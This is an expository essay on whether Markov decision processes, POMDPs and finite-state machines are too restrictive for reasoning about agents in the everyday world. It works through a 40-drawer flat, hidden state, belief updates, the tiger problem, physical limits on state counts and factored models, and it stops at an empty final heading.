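# Are Markov decision processes and small state machines too restrictive for reasoning about agents in the everyday world?

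## What it means to model an environment

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The model goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Many theorems about very capable agents also assume an MDP, usually with finitely many states and nothing hidden from the agent.

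In everyday life, by contrast, most of a house is out of sight at any moment, and each extra object with two possible states doubles the number of states the house can be in. Some researchers conclude that we can learn little about agents in such a world from results about MDPs or about machines with few internal states. Others answer that all models are simplifications and that this one is useful. Judging between these views requires careful definitions, because "a finite MDP" combines several assumptions that can fail separately.

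### Actions, observations and rewards

The loosest description in common use has no states in it at all. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, each from a finite set. Everything so far makes up the history, hₜ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. An environment is a rule that gives the odds of the next observation after any history and any action:

e(o | h, a) = the probability of observation o after history h and action a

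Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define environments this way and note that the definition covers MDPs and partially observable MDPs, whether or not the task ever restarts. A policy is the agent's corresponding rule, where π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. The probability of any history under that policy is the product of the two rules' probabilities at each step. Gelb, in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, uses the example of a bird with three levers, each of which drops seeds with some fixed probability. If the bird chooses lever 1 or lever 2 with equal probability, and lever 1 drops no seeds with probability 0.3, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

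Reward is a number rₜ that arrives at each step and stands for how much the designer wants that outcome. For an agent that may run for ever the total could be infinite, so theorists usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected total:

V(π, e) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Regret is the shortfall against the best policy for the same environment, where the maximum runs over all policies π′:

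Regret(π, e) = max V(π′, e) − V(π, e)

The bird's regret is the gap between its harvest and that of a bird that knew exactly how the levers worked from the start. Achieving zero regret in one known environment requires no learning, since some fixed policy is already the best one there. It is harder to find a single policy with low regret in every environment on a long list.

Even this description assumes that the agent is outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Leike (2016) calls this model dualistic in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. It fits a chess program, but it fits a robot less well because the robot's processor is part of the environment the robot acts in.

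### What a state adds

A state s is a description of the environment at one moment. It has the Markov property if

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and a reward R(s, a). Once you know the present state and action, the past gives no further information about what comes next. The agent observes the state itself, so its last observation contains everything relevant, and it can forget its history and still act as well as any agent could.

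A partially observed MDP (POMDP) keeps the states and transitions of an MDP but hides the states from the agent. After the move to s′, the agent receives only an observation o, with probability Q(o | s′). The process is still Markov in s but generally not in o.

A finite-state machine has a finite set of internal states m. An input x moves it to m′ = u(m, x), and it then emits the output g(m′). If the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations, the machine is an environment, a finite POMDP without randomness. If the inputs are observations and the outputs are actions, it is an agent with limited memory. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) builds its deterministic agents from two such functions, one that picks an action from the current memory and one that updates the memory. A theorem about "small machines" may therefore restrict the environment, the agent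 or both.

One more condition turns up in theorem after theorem. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states s and s′, some policy gets the agent from s to s′ in a finite expected number of steps. The diameter measures how long the worst such journey takes, if the agent travels as fast as it can:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π]

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) points out that a finite MDP has a finite diameter D exactly when it is communicating. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) gives an everyday reason for assuming this, which is that the agent can then always recover from a wrong action. Learners need to be able to recover because they find out which actions are wrong by taking them.

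Whether an environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can always get back to a state it has left, does not depend on how much of the environment the agent sees, though communication and full observability are often assumed together. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) insist on this in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Replacing MDPs with POMDPs would not satisfy them, because they object to the assumptions, usually made with both models, that the set of states is finite and that the agent can return to earlier states. They remark that in the real world you can never return to the state you were in before you read their sentence.

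### From bandits to arbitrary histories

The classes of environment are nested, and the simplest are bandits, named after slot machines, where e(o | h, a) depends only on a. Gelb's bird is in a bandit environment. Its past presses change what it knows but not the levers, so it only has to decide how long to keep trying levers that look worse before it settles on one. In a contextual bandit, which is slightly richer, the agent sees a situation before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) treats the contextual bandit as an MDP that lasts a single step.

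In a finite MDP, actions can also affect later rewards. Suppose, in a variation on an example of Gelb's, that a lever always gives food unless it was the last one the bird visited, in which case it gives food half the time. A bird that alternates between two levers eats at every step, while a bird that keeps pressing the same lever eats only half the time. If a sign shows the last lever visited, the result is an MDP with one state per lever, plus one for the start. Leike notes that a bandit is an MDP with a single state.

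A finite MDP can also be very large. Merging the last four video frames into a single observation turns most Atari 2600 games into MDPs. The console has 128 bytes of memory, which allows up to 256¹²⁸ states, a number with more than 300 digits. Leike adds that the vast majority of these states never come up in play, and that learning programs have handled the games anyway.

Without the sign, the bird must remember which lever it pressed last. Finite POMDPs add cases like this, where the right action can depend on things the agent saw or did earlier and cannot see now. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in a lecture titled *Beyond the Markov Property*, give the example of an agent in a 14 × 14 grid that sees only a 7 × 7 window and the direction it faces, so many positions can produce the same view. Environments that contain other learners also belong at this level. Leike observes that the MDP framework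 needs the agent to be more powerful than its environment, because a learning agent chooses its actions based on its whole history and so is not Markov in its latest observation. When two learners share an environment, neither faces an MDP unless each can read the other's memory.

Computable environments are a broader class than finite POMDPs. They are environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate from the history, and their memory has no fixed limit. One example is a lamp that lights only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever the agent does. A machine with k states and an unchanging input must return to an earlier state within k steps and then repeat itself, so its dark stretches cannot keep growing as the lamp's do. A program of a few lines can produce this pattern, but a finite POMDP cannot do so reliably, even with randomness.

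Bowling and Elelimy go further and drop computability as well. *Position* (2026), which argues for agents that keep learning after release, adopts the same framework. Using the history itself as the state makes the Markov property hold trivially. The drawback of this generality is that no history ever occurs twice, so the set of states is infinite and the environment cannot be communicating.

It is not obvious how general a class of environments is needed to model the actual world. Leike argues that computable environments probably suffice, because the current theories of physics are computable and a physical system of finite volume and finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But the argument about information also supports a smaller class. A sealed region with finite information has finitely many distinguishable states, so a finite POMDP could in principle model it. Real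 rooms are not sealed, however, and a model that is possible in principle may not be practical.

### A flat with forty drawers

A robot is in a flat with 40 drawers, each open or shut, and a key in one of them. The robot can walk to a drawer, open or shut it, and pick up the key if it sees it. A full description of the flat lists where the robot stands, which drawers are open and where the key is. The drawers and key alone allow about 44 trillion combinations.

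The flat is not an MDP if the state is the picture from the robot's camera. At the start, the camera shows 40 shut drawers, and the key is equally likely to be in any of them. The robot opens drawers 1 to 12, finds them all empty, shuts them and goes back to the door. The camera shows the same picture as before, but the chance that the key is in drawer 1 has dropped from 1/40 to zero, and the chance that it is in drawer 13 has risen from 1/40 to 1/28. The Markov property fails because opening the same drawer now has different odds of revealing the key, even though the picture is the same.

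Glass fronts on the drawers would fix this, since the robot could then see where the key is. Another fix keeps the drawers opaque and removes the key's location from the state. If nobody ever moves the key, "the key is in drawer 17" can be part of the environment's rule instead. The flat is then one of 40 different MDPs, each fully observed, and the robot does not know which. This fix fails if a flatmate moves the key while the robot is in the kitchen.

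The choice also changes what regret measures. Suppose the robot loses one point for each drawer it opens, with no discounting. In the MDP with the key in drawer 17, the best policy opens only that drawer. A robot that searches the drawers in order opens 20.5 on average across the 40 possible hiding places, so its average regret is 19.5. If we instead describe the flat as a single POMDP in which somebody hides the key at random, no policy can average fewer than 20.5 openings, so the same search has zero regret. A regret bound is hard to interpret unless you know what its author put into the environment and what into the list of possible environments.

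The robot must be able to see the key, and the state must also include everything else that affects the future. If a drawer jams after its hundredth opening, the state must include a count of openings. If the wood swells in summer, it must include the season. If a flatmate learns where the robot tends to look and hides the key elsewhere, it must include the flatmate's memory. The robot's position must be limited to finitely many spots, and the camera must be accurate. For the flat to be communicating, the robot must always be able to close the drawers and recover the key. This rules out traps, such as an open window above a canal.

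A modeller can patch most of these holes by adding to the state, so it is unclear whether a situation has a single correct MDP. Turner considers a version of this worry in *MDPs are not subjective*, where he asks why we shouldn't model a ghost in a video game as secretly being an astronomical number of different end states. His reply starts from the observations that the trained policy actually receives. Fixing this interface removes much of the modeller's freedom, but in the flat the interface is the camera, whose images are not Markov.

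### Three complaints under one name

People who call MDPs or small machines too restrictive may have any of three complaints in mind, and they call for different evidence.

One complaint is about representation, that no model of the given kind behaves as the world does. Majeed (2021) makes this complaint in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, where he sets finite MDPs aside as a starting point because the real world is too "messy" for them. An example can settle such a complaint. The camera picture after 12 empty drawers shows that the flat is not an MDP whose states are what the robot sees, and no amount of computing power will change that. The complaint is much weaker against finite POMDPs, since one can model the flat and the flatmate if the flatmate's memory is finite.

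Another question is how much computation a model requires. A model may represent the flat perfectly and still be useless because it has trillions of states, too many for any robot to visit or plan over. The evidence on this question consists of lower bounds and running times, and simple models start with an advantage. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, called finite, fully observed MDPs the simplest interesting class and reasonably well understood, and found the algorithms for richer classes much more brittle. He therefore thought it sensible to reduce real problems to finite MDPs, although someone then has to work out what the right state is. Majeed similarly sees no harm in an agent whose compressed picture of the world happens to be an MDP, as long as the theory did not begin by assuming that the world is one.

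The remaining objection, which concerns theory more than robotics, is that results about these models may not transfer to other environments. A theorem proved for finite communicating MDPs covers only those MDPs, and readers are misled if they apply its conclusion to agents in other environments without a new proof. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, examines one such theorem, which states that an environment's transition probabilities can be reconstructed from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. The original proof assumed a finite, communicating environment that the agent observes fully. Cifuentes considers full observability a weakness of the result, because real environments are often only partly observable, and offers an extension that drops this assumption. His definitions still require the environment's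 underlying process to be finite and communicating.

Much of the disagreement over simple models arises because people answer one objection with evidence about another. When Michael Cohen argued against finite MDPs as the default in safety research, in *How important are MDPs for AGI safety*, several replies defended them because they make proofs easier. That is a good reason to start with finite MDPs, but it doesn't show whether a given proof still holds when parts of the environment are hidden and outside events can affect it. The only way to find out is to check where the proof uses the assumption of a finite MDP.

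## Hidden state: when the agent does not see everything that matters

Hidden state is the part of the state that affects the future and that the present observation does not show. The key in the flat is an example, and so is the flatmate's memory of where the robot tends to look. A precise test needs only the rule e, which gives the odds of the next observation. An environment has hidden state, as far as the agent is concerned, if two possible histories h and h′ end in the same observation and yet, for some action a and some observation o,

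e(o | h, a) ≠ e(o | h′, a)

where o includes the reward. If no such pair of histories exists, the latest observation already works as a Markov state. The test also sorts out a borderline case. Suppose the flatmate rolls a die behind a screen before every step, and the roll affects only that step. The die is out of sight and it matters, but no history gives any clue to the next roll, so the agent can treat it as chance.

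State can be hidden because something is out of view, like a key in a shut drawer, or because it looks the same as something else. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an office robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of a floor, but not whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. Its sensors also make mistakes, so a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. In an example from Cifuentes, the sensor is right whenever it works but sometimes returns only a failure signal. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) notes that agents in real environments, whether physical or virtual, rarely have complete information about the state.

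### Chance, ignorance and change

Randomness alone does not create hidden state. If a drawer sticks one time in ten regardless of what happened before, a robot that sees the whole flat and knows these odds gains nothing by remembering past events.

A robot can also see everything without knowing the rules. If the drawers have glass fronts but the robot does not know how often drawer 3 sticks, it should remember its earlier attempts, because they are its only evidence. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore asks separately whether the agent sees the state and whether it knows the dynamics. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, makes the same distinction. The decision maker in a POMDP knows all the probabilities and lacks only the current state, while a different literature deals with unknown probabilities.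 However, a modeller can treat an unknown rule that never changes as a hidden part of the state, like the key's location in the flat, if they are willing to assign probabilities to the possible rules.

Rules that change over time are harder to represent as hidden state. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on the date, and Zhu assumes that they stay fixed throughout an episode. If the wood swells in summer, the season belongs in the state, though it is hidden from a robot without a calendar. Adding it works because the seasons follow a fixed pattern. The same remedy fails if a carpenter may one day replace the drawers with a kind that nobody thought to list. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls physical systems inherently non-stationary, meaning that they keep changing, but also uses the POMDP as its formal model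 of an agent in the physical world. These two positions are compatible only if the changes follow a fixed law whose variables are all in the state.

### Two states that look alike

A small example from Cifuentes shows how hidden state affects an agent without memory. The example has three states and two actions, a and b. The agent receives the same observation in s₁ and s₂, and a different one in the goal, s₃. Transitions are deterministic, and an agent that starts in s₁ must use both actions to reach the goal. To make the rules specific, suppose a leads from s₁ to s₂, b leads from s₂ to s₃, and the wrong action leaves the agent where it is.

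A deterministic policy that uses only the present observation must choose the same action in s₁ and s₂. The agent never reaches the goal, because choosing a takes it to s₂ and keeps it there, and choosing b keeps it in s₁. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the goal with probability one. It takes four steps on average, and the chance that it has not arrived after n steps is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, or about 1% after ten steps. Randomizing could not beat every deterministic policy in a finite MDP with known rules, where some deterministic policy that looks only at the state is always optimal. The randomizing agent would also reach s₃ if s₃ looked like the other two states, but it would not know that it had arrived. Cifuentes remarks on this oddity, which arises whenever goals refer to real states and the agent sees only observations.

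Now let the agent remember its last action. If it has not reached the goal, it must be in s₂ after doing a and in s₁ after doing b. An agent that does a and then b reaches the goal in two steps, as fast as an agent that sees the state. Until the agent reaches the goal, its observation and last action together make up a Markov state.

Forgetting can do much more harm than adding two steps. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe an endless task with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it in place. The right action in one state is the wrong one in the other. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted rewards are as follows.

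| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always acts correctly | 10 |
| Alternates the two actions, wrong at the first step | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 0 |
| Repeats one action, right at the first step | −8 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that learning programs designed for MDPs cannot be relied on to get worse only gradually as more of the state is hidden, and they note that raising R can make the loss as large as you like. The second point proves little, because raising R scales every total on the list. The stronger evidence is that the best deterministic policy without memory loses 18 of the 20 points between the best and worst possible totals.

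These examples were designed to make agents without memory fail, and ordinary tasks may be easier for them. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that such agents can do fairly well in many partially observable domains, although the standard learning methods often fail to find the good policies. Remembering one action is also not always enough. If action a sometimes failed, the agent in Cifuentes's example could do a and still be in s₁. It could then no longer work out where it was from its last action, and would need a way to weigh the possibilities.

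### Belief states

An agent that knows the probabilities of the POMDP can keep a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability it should give to state s after everything it has seen and done. When it takes action a and then observes o, its new belief is

b′(s′) = Q(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

Q depends on the action here because what the robot sees depends on where it looks. Zhu divides the calculation into two steps. The first, the sum over s, predicts how the state of the world has probably changed since the last belief. The second, multiplying by Q, corrects that prediction by favouring the states that make the actual observation likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

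Suppose the flat has only four drawers, all so cluttered that a search of the right one finds the key 80% of the time. The key is equally likely to be in any of them, so each starts with probability 0.25. The robot searches drawer 1 and finds nothing. Searching does not move the key, so the prediction step changes nothing. An empty search has probability 0.2 if the key is in drawer 1 and probability 1 if it is in any other drawer. Multiplying each drawer's starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.0625 for drawer 1 and 0.3125 for each of the others, which have become more likely although the robot has not searched them.

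The prediction step matters once the flatmate comes home. Before the robot's next search, there is a 20% chance that the flatmate takes the key out and drops it into one of the four drawers at random. The belief in drawer 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10, and the belief in each other drawer becomes 0.30. The formula accounts for how quickly the robot's search result goes out of date.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a row of four squares and can recognise only the third, which is the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. At first the agent is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities it assigns to those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same result, they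 are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end of the row, although it has seen only identical empty squares.

### A POMDP as an MDP over beliefs

In the earlier example with four cluttered drawers and the flatmate away, if the robot searches every drawer once and finds nothing, each drawer has the product 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by the total brings all four beliefs back to 0.25. The robot now knows that it has been unlucky, but this does not help it decide where to look. Its best plan is the same as at the start, because the two histories lead to the same belief.

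The same reasoning works in any finite POMDP. The probability of the next observation is

Pr(o | b, a) = Σ over s′ of [ Q(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ]

and nothing in it refers to the past except b. Once the observation arrives, the old belief, the action and the observation fix the new belief exactly. The odds of each possible next belief therefore depend only on the present belief and action, so beliefs have the Markov property even when observations do not. The expected reward also depends only on these two, since it is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The result is an MDP whose states are the beliefs, usually called the belief MDP. The agent sees its state in full, because the agent can calculate its own belief, and Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a best policy for the belief MDP is also a best policy for the original POMDP.

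The idea comes from control theory. Åström was one of several researchers who formulated such problems in the 1960s (*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, 1965). Monahan credits another, Striebel, with proving that, for a wide class of control problems, the belief contains all the information needed to make a decision.

We can convert any finite POMDP into an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs, so MDPs can handle hidden state. This belief MDP keeps the Markov property, but it has a continuum of states even when the original problem has only two. With two hidden states, a belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and with four drawers it is a point in a solid tetrahedron. Solving the belief MDP exactly is usually much harder than solving a finite MDP.

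The conversion can also turn a communicating MDP into one that is not communicating. Suppose the robot can carry the key from any drawer to any other, so that every arrangement of the flat is reachable from every other. Once the robot has found the key, it always knows where the key is, provided nobody else moves it. No sequence of actions returns the robot to a belief of 0.25 for each drawer. A theorem about finite communicating MDPs therefore does not automatically extend to POMDPs when we treat beliefs as states.

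The construction also assumes that the agent starts with the right probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues notice that the belief MDP appears to reward an agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief calculated from a correct model gives the true odds of each state, so the expected reward is also correct. If the model is incorrect, this defence fails, and the agent could choose actions to gain rewards that exist only in its calculations.

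### When looking is worth an action

An agent in an MDP with known rules never has a reason to gather information, because it already sees the state and nothing else it could find out would help it predict the future. If looking around loses the agent one point and changes nothing in the flat, it is worth exactly as much as losing a point to stand still with the camera off. This holds only when the rules are known, because the bird that does not know what its levers do has good reason to try them. When part of the state is hidden, looking can be worthwhile even if the agent knows every rule, because what it sees can change what it should do next.

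The standard example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1 point, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After a door opens, the game starts again with the tiger placed at random.

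An agent that has heard nothing would lose 45 points on average by opening a door. If it listens once, it is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door still has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the same side, its confidence rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7. When the game repeats indefinitely and later rewards are discounted, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. Ignoring discounting, this policy takes about 2.7 listens per door opened and earns about 4 points net, compared with 10 for an agent that can see the tiger.

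It is not enough to guess the most probable state and act as if the guess were true. With the same numbers, an agent that does this opens a door after one listen and loses 6.5 points on average. The approach does work for an important class of problems. Zhu describes systems that change linearly, with bell-shaped noise and penalties that grow with the square of the error. The best controller for these systems takes its average estimate of the state and applies the rule it would use if it could see the state. Its actions don't affect how accurate its estimates are, so it gains nothing by acting to get information. Engineers have built much of control theory on this case, but it doesn't cover a robot searching drawers, because where the robot looks determines what it learns.

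Information has value because of the shape of the value function. A complete plan says what to do after every possible observation. Its expected total from belief b is the average of its totals from the different states, weighted by b, so its graph is a straight line when there are two hidden states. V(b) is the value of the best plan at each belief, so its graph is the upper edge of many straight lines, a curve that sags in the middle. An observation that does not change the world can move the belief up or down, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the old belief. On a sagging curve, the average height at the new beliefs is at least the height at the old one. An observation that takes away no reward therefore cannot hurt an agent with correct probabilities, and an agent should give up reward for information when the expected rise in V is larger than the reward given up.

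A POMDP does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that almost all actions do both. For example, their office robot may discover that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

In the tiger problem, the agent can act as well as possible without calculating beliefs. It only has to count how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. The count runs from −2 to +2, so a machine with five internal states is enough. But if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five and the count needs eleven values, even though the problem still has two hidden states, two observations and three actions. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general limit on how much memory the best policy needs, given the size of the problem.

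### POMDPs in work on current agents

Several papers from 2026 use the POMDP as the general description of an agent's situation. Some are about language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as searching the web or editing a file. Others are about world models in the broad sense of learned models of how an environment behaves and responds to actions. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) uses a POMDP to represent the "generic problem of an agent in an environment". Zhu uses one for agents that have to work in many different kitchens, offices and warehouses, and must also infer what kind of place they are in from what they see. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses one because an agent's sensors cover only its surroundings, while events further away keep affecting those surroundings. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) is about language-model agents that choose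 among many tools, and considers the POMDP natural because such agents do not observe the underlying state of their environment.

The popularity of this notation is good evidence that researchers no longer expect agents to see everything, but much weaker evidence that everyday environments are finite POMDPs, because much of this work never lists the states or calculates a belief over them. *PABU* (2026) explains that in practice nobody knows the environment's rules or the correct way to summarise a history. Standard language-model agents therefore receive their whole history as a growing text, which raises costs, brings in irrelevant material and often leads to poor or repeated actions. The paper instead trains the agent to update a short written summary after each step and act on that. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) replaces the belief with the task description and as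 much recent history as fits into the model's input. If the robot saw the key go into drawer 3 and that observation has since dropped out of the input, the information is lost, whereas a true belief state would retain it.

Other researchers stay closer to the theory. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tries to learn the starting, transition, observation and reward probabilities from incomplete observations, so that an agent can update its beliefs and plan. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds explicit beliefs to language models. *Sparsity Is Necessary* allows the agent's belief to be wrong and measures the error as the largest gap between its probabilities and those in the correct belief.

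The exact update formula sums over every possible state, which is easy with four drawers. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) considers an agent that works in a company's computer systems, where it might change a customer's record and get back the updated record or an error message. The paper rules out writing the full state of these systems into the language model's input, because the state is too large and the agent cannot access all of it.

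## How many states the everyday world has

An agent that keeps exact beliefs must assign a probability to every state, so the number of states matters. Theorems about MDPs usually require only that this number be finite. To use the model directly, an agent also needs few enough states to store a value for each or visit them all, and many finite sets are far too large for that.

### Counting the flat

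The flat has 44 trillion states because its 40 drawers have 2⁴⁰ possible settings, about 1.1 trillion, and the key can be in any of 40 places. With n drawers the count is n × 2ⁿ, so adding a forty-first drawer multiplies it by 2.05.

| Drawers | States | Storage at one byte per state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 10 kilobytes |
| 20 | 21 million | 21 megabytes |
| 40 | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 44 terabytes |
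| 60 | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 69 million terabytes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ terabytes |

A few large disks could hold the table for 40 drawers, but a robot that visited one state per second would need 1.4 million years to see every state. No one could build a table for 100 drawers. Real flats also contain much more than drawers. Twelve different cups that can each be in any of eight places have about 69 billion arrangements, and adding them to the 40-drawer flat raises its number of states to 3 × 10²⁴.

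These numbers depend on how much detail the modeller includes. If the model records ten positions for each drawer, the drawers alone have 10⁴⁰ settings. The flat therefore has a definite number of states only under a chosen description, unless physics limits how fine a description can be.

### Physical limits on the number of states

Physics does appear to set such a limit. Bekenstein (1981), in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*, argued that a system of radius R and energy E has an entropy S of at most

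S ≤ 2πRE / ħc

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Entropy here means the natural logarithm of the number of quantum states open to the system, which is the definition in *Proof of the Quantum Bound on Specific Entropy for Free Fields* (1989). That paper proves the bound for a simple kind of quantum field in a cavity of any shape.

Dividing the bound by ln 2 converts it to bits, giving about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. If the flat fits inside a sphere of radius 5 metres and contains 5 tonnes of matter, its limit is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ bits, so the number of states is at most 2 raised to that power. This limit is very loose. Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, derives another that is usually much tighter. For comparison, 5 tonnes of water at room temperature has an entropy of about 2 ×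 10³⁰ bits.

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, applied limits of this kind to the observable universe. He estimated that it can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and energy, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information, and that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the big bang. According to *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, Lloyd concluded from this that the universe is a computer with a vast but finite memory. If so, the whole world is a finite-state machine, and theorems about finite environments might seem beyond objection.

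The physics does not quite establish this. If the universe is infinite, Lloyd's figures cover only the part that could have affected us so far. Lloyd notes that more galaxies come into view as the universe ages. The number of available bits therefore grows, whereas a finite-state machine has a fixed set of states. The figures also count only quantum states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty, but a quantum system can be in any of a continuum of superpositions of those states. Lloyd considers his numbers uncontroversial as limits on computation, but the picture of the universe as a computer more debatable.

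Even if the world is a finite-state machine, this mainly guarantees that it will eventually repeat itself, provided it runs without chance. That may take as many steps as there are states. A chest of 400 drawers, each open or shut, has 2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ settings. This is more than the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate, so all the matter in the universe could not have gone through every setting since the big bang, even if it had done nothing else. Complexity Explorer, which offers teaching material on complex systems, credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with the observation that a few hundred elements are enough for this. An agent in such a world will never see the same complete state twice, so for its purposes the number of states is effectively infinite.

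The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A finite world need not meet either assumption, since an agent may see only part of it and a broken cup may be beyond repair. So even if physicists confirm that the world is finite, that gives little support to applying a theorem about finite communicating MDPs to a robot in a flat.

### Factored descriptions

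An environment with many states can still be manageable, as the Atari games show. One reason is that its description can be short.

We can describe the flat in a few words, as 40 drawers that are each open or shut, with a key in one of them. This is a factored description, which writes the state as a list of variables, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and gives a separate rule for each variable. The rules are local if each variable's next value depends only on the action and on a few variables, known as its parents. When the variables also change independently of one another, given the present state and the action, the transition probability is a product:

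P(x′ | x, a) = P₁(x₁′ | parents of x₁, a) × … × Pₙ(xₙ′ | parents of xₙ, a)

If there are n yes-or-no variables with at most k parents each, the rules need at most n × 2ᵏ numbers for each action. A full table needs a probability for every pair of states, or about 2²ⁿ numbers. With 40 variables and three parents each, the rules need 320 numbers and the full table needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

The flat needs even fewer, because all its drawers follow the same rule. A drawer is open at the next step if the robot opens it, shut if the robot shuts it, and otherwise unchanged. Adding a drawer doubles the number of states but adds only one more copy of this rule.

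Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, discusses a strict version of this idea, called a finite factored set, in the podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021). A factor divides the states into groups, such as those with drawer 1 of a filing cabinet open and those with it shut. The factors describe the set completely if choosing one group from each factor always picks out exactly one state. The number of states is then the product of the numbers of groups. A filing cabinet with four drawers and a catch that allows only one to be open at a time has five states. Since 5 is prime, no combination of smaller factors can describe it. We can still use four yes-or-no variables, but 11 of the 16 combinations never occur, and the rule for each drawer must depend on the others.

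Hidden state limits how much a factored description helps, because what the agent knows may be harder to describe than the world. Suppose each of the 40 drawers has an independent 50% chance of containing a pair of socks. The robot's belief is then a list of 40 probabilities. It weighs the whole chest and learns that exactly 20 drawers contain socks. Each drawer still has a 50% chance, but only 138 billion of the 1.1 trillion combinations remain possible, and looking into 39 drawers would tell the robot what is in the last. The list of 40 probabilities no longer describes everything the robot knows. The belief can still be stated in one short sentence, but after many readings of this kind there may be no short description of it.

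### When a small table is enough

Most variables in the everyday world make no difference to most tasks. If the robot knows that the key is in drawer 17 and only has to fetch it, a table of three states is enough: the drawer is shut, the drawer is open with the key inside, or the robot has the key. The table omits the other 39 drawers because they affect neither the reward nor the transitions between these states.

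Suppose the states are divided into groups so that, for every action, any two states in the same group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group. The groups then form a smaller MDP, and an agent that tracks only its current group can do as well as one that tracks the full state. If an open drawer 16 stopped drawer 17 from opening, the groups above would not meet this condition, and the table would need one more variable.

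In practice the groups often fail the test. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) consider the Markov assumption unrealistic because most practical environments either hide part of the state or force the agent to group states together. They study an agent that sees only which group it is in. They modify Q-learning, a standard method that learns a score for each action in each state, so that the agent settles on one action when it enters a group. They prove that the modified method converges to the best policy that uses only the current group, under a weaker condition than the one in earlier work.

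So an agent can learn to use a small table even when the lumping is imperfect. But the best policy based on such a table may still be bad, as in the example from Singh and colleagues with two states that look alike, and better learning cannot improve on it.

The defenders of simple models are right that the size of the world is no objection to using a small MDP for a particular task. Their argument is weaker for theorems about an agent that must handle every task. A robot that may have to find any object in the flat, for example, cannot decide in advance which drawers to ignore. It could use a separate small MDP for each task, but someone or something would have to work out which variables each MDP needs.

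### A sequence that no finite machine produces

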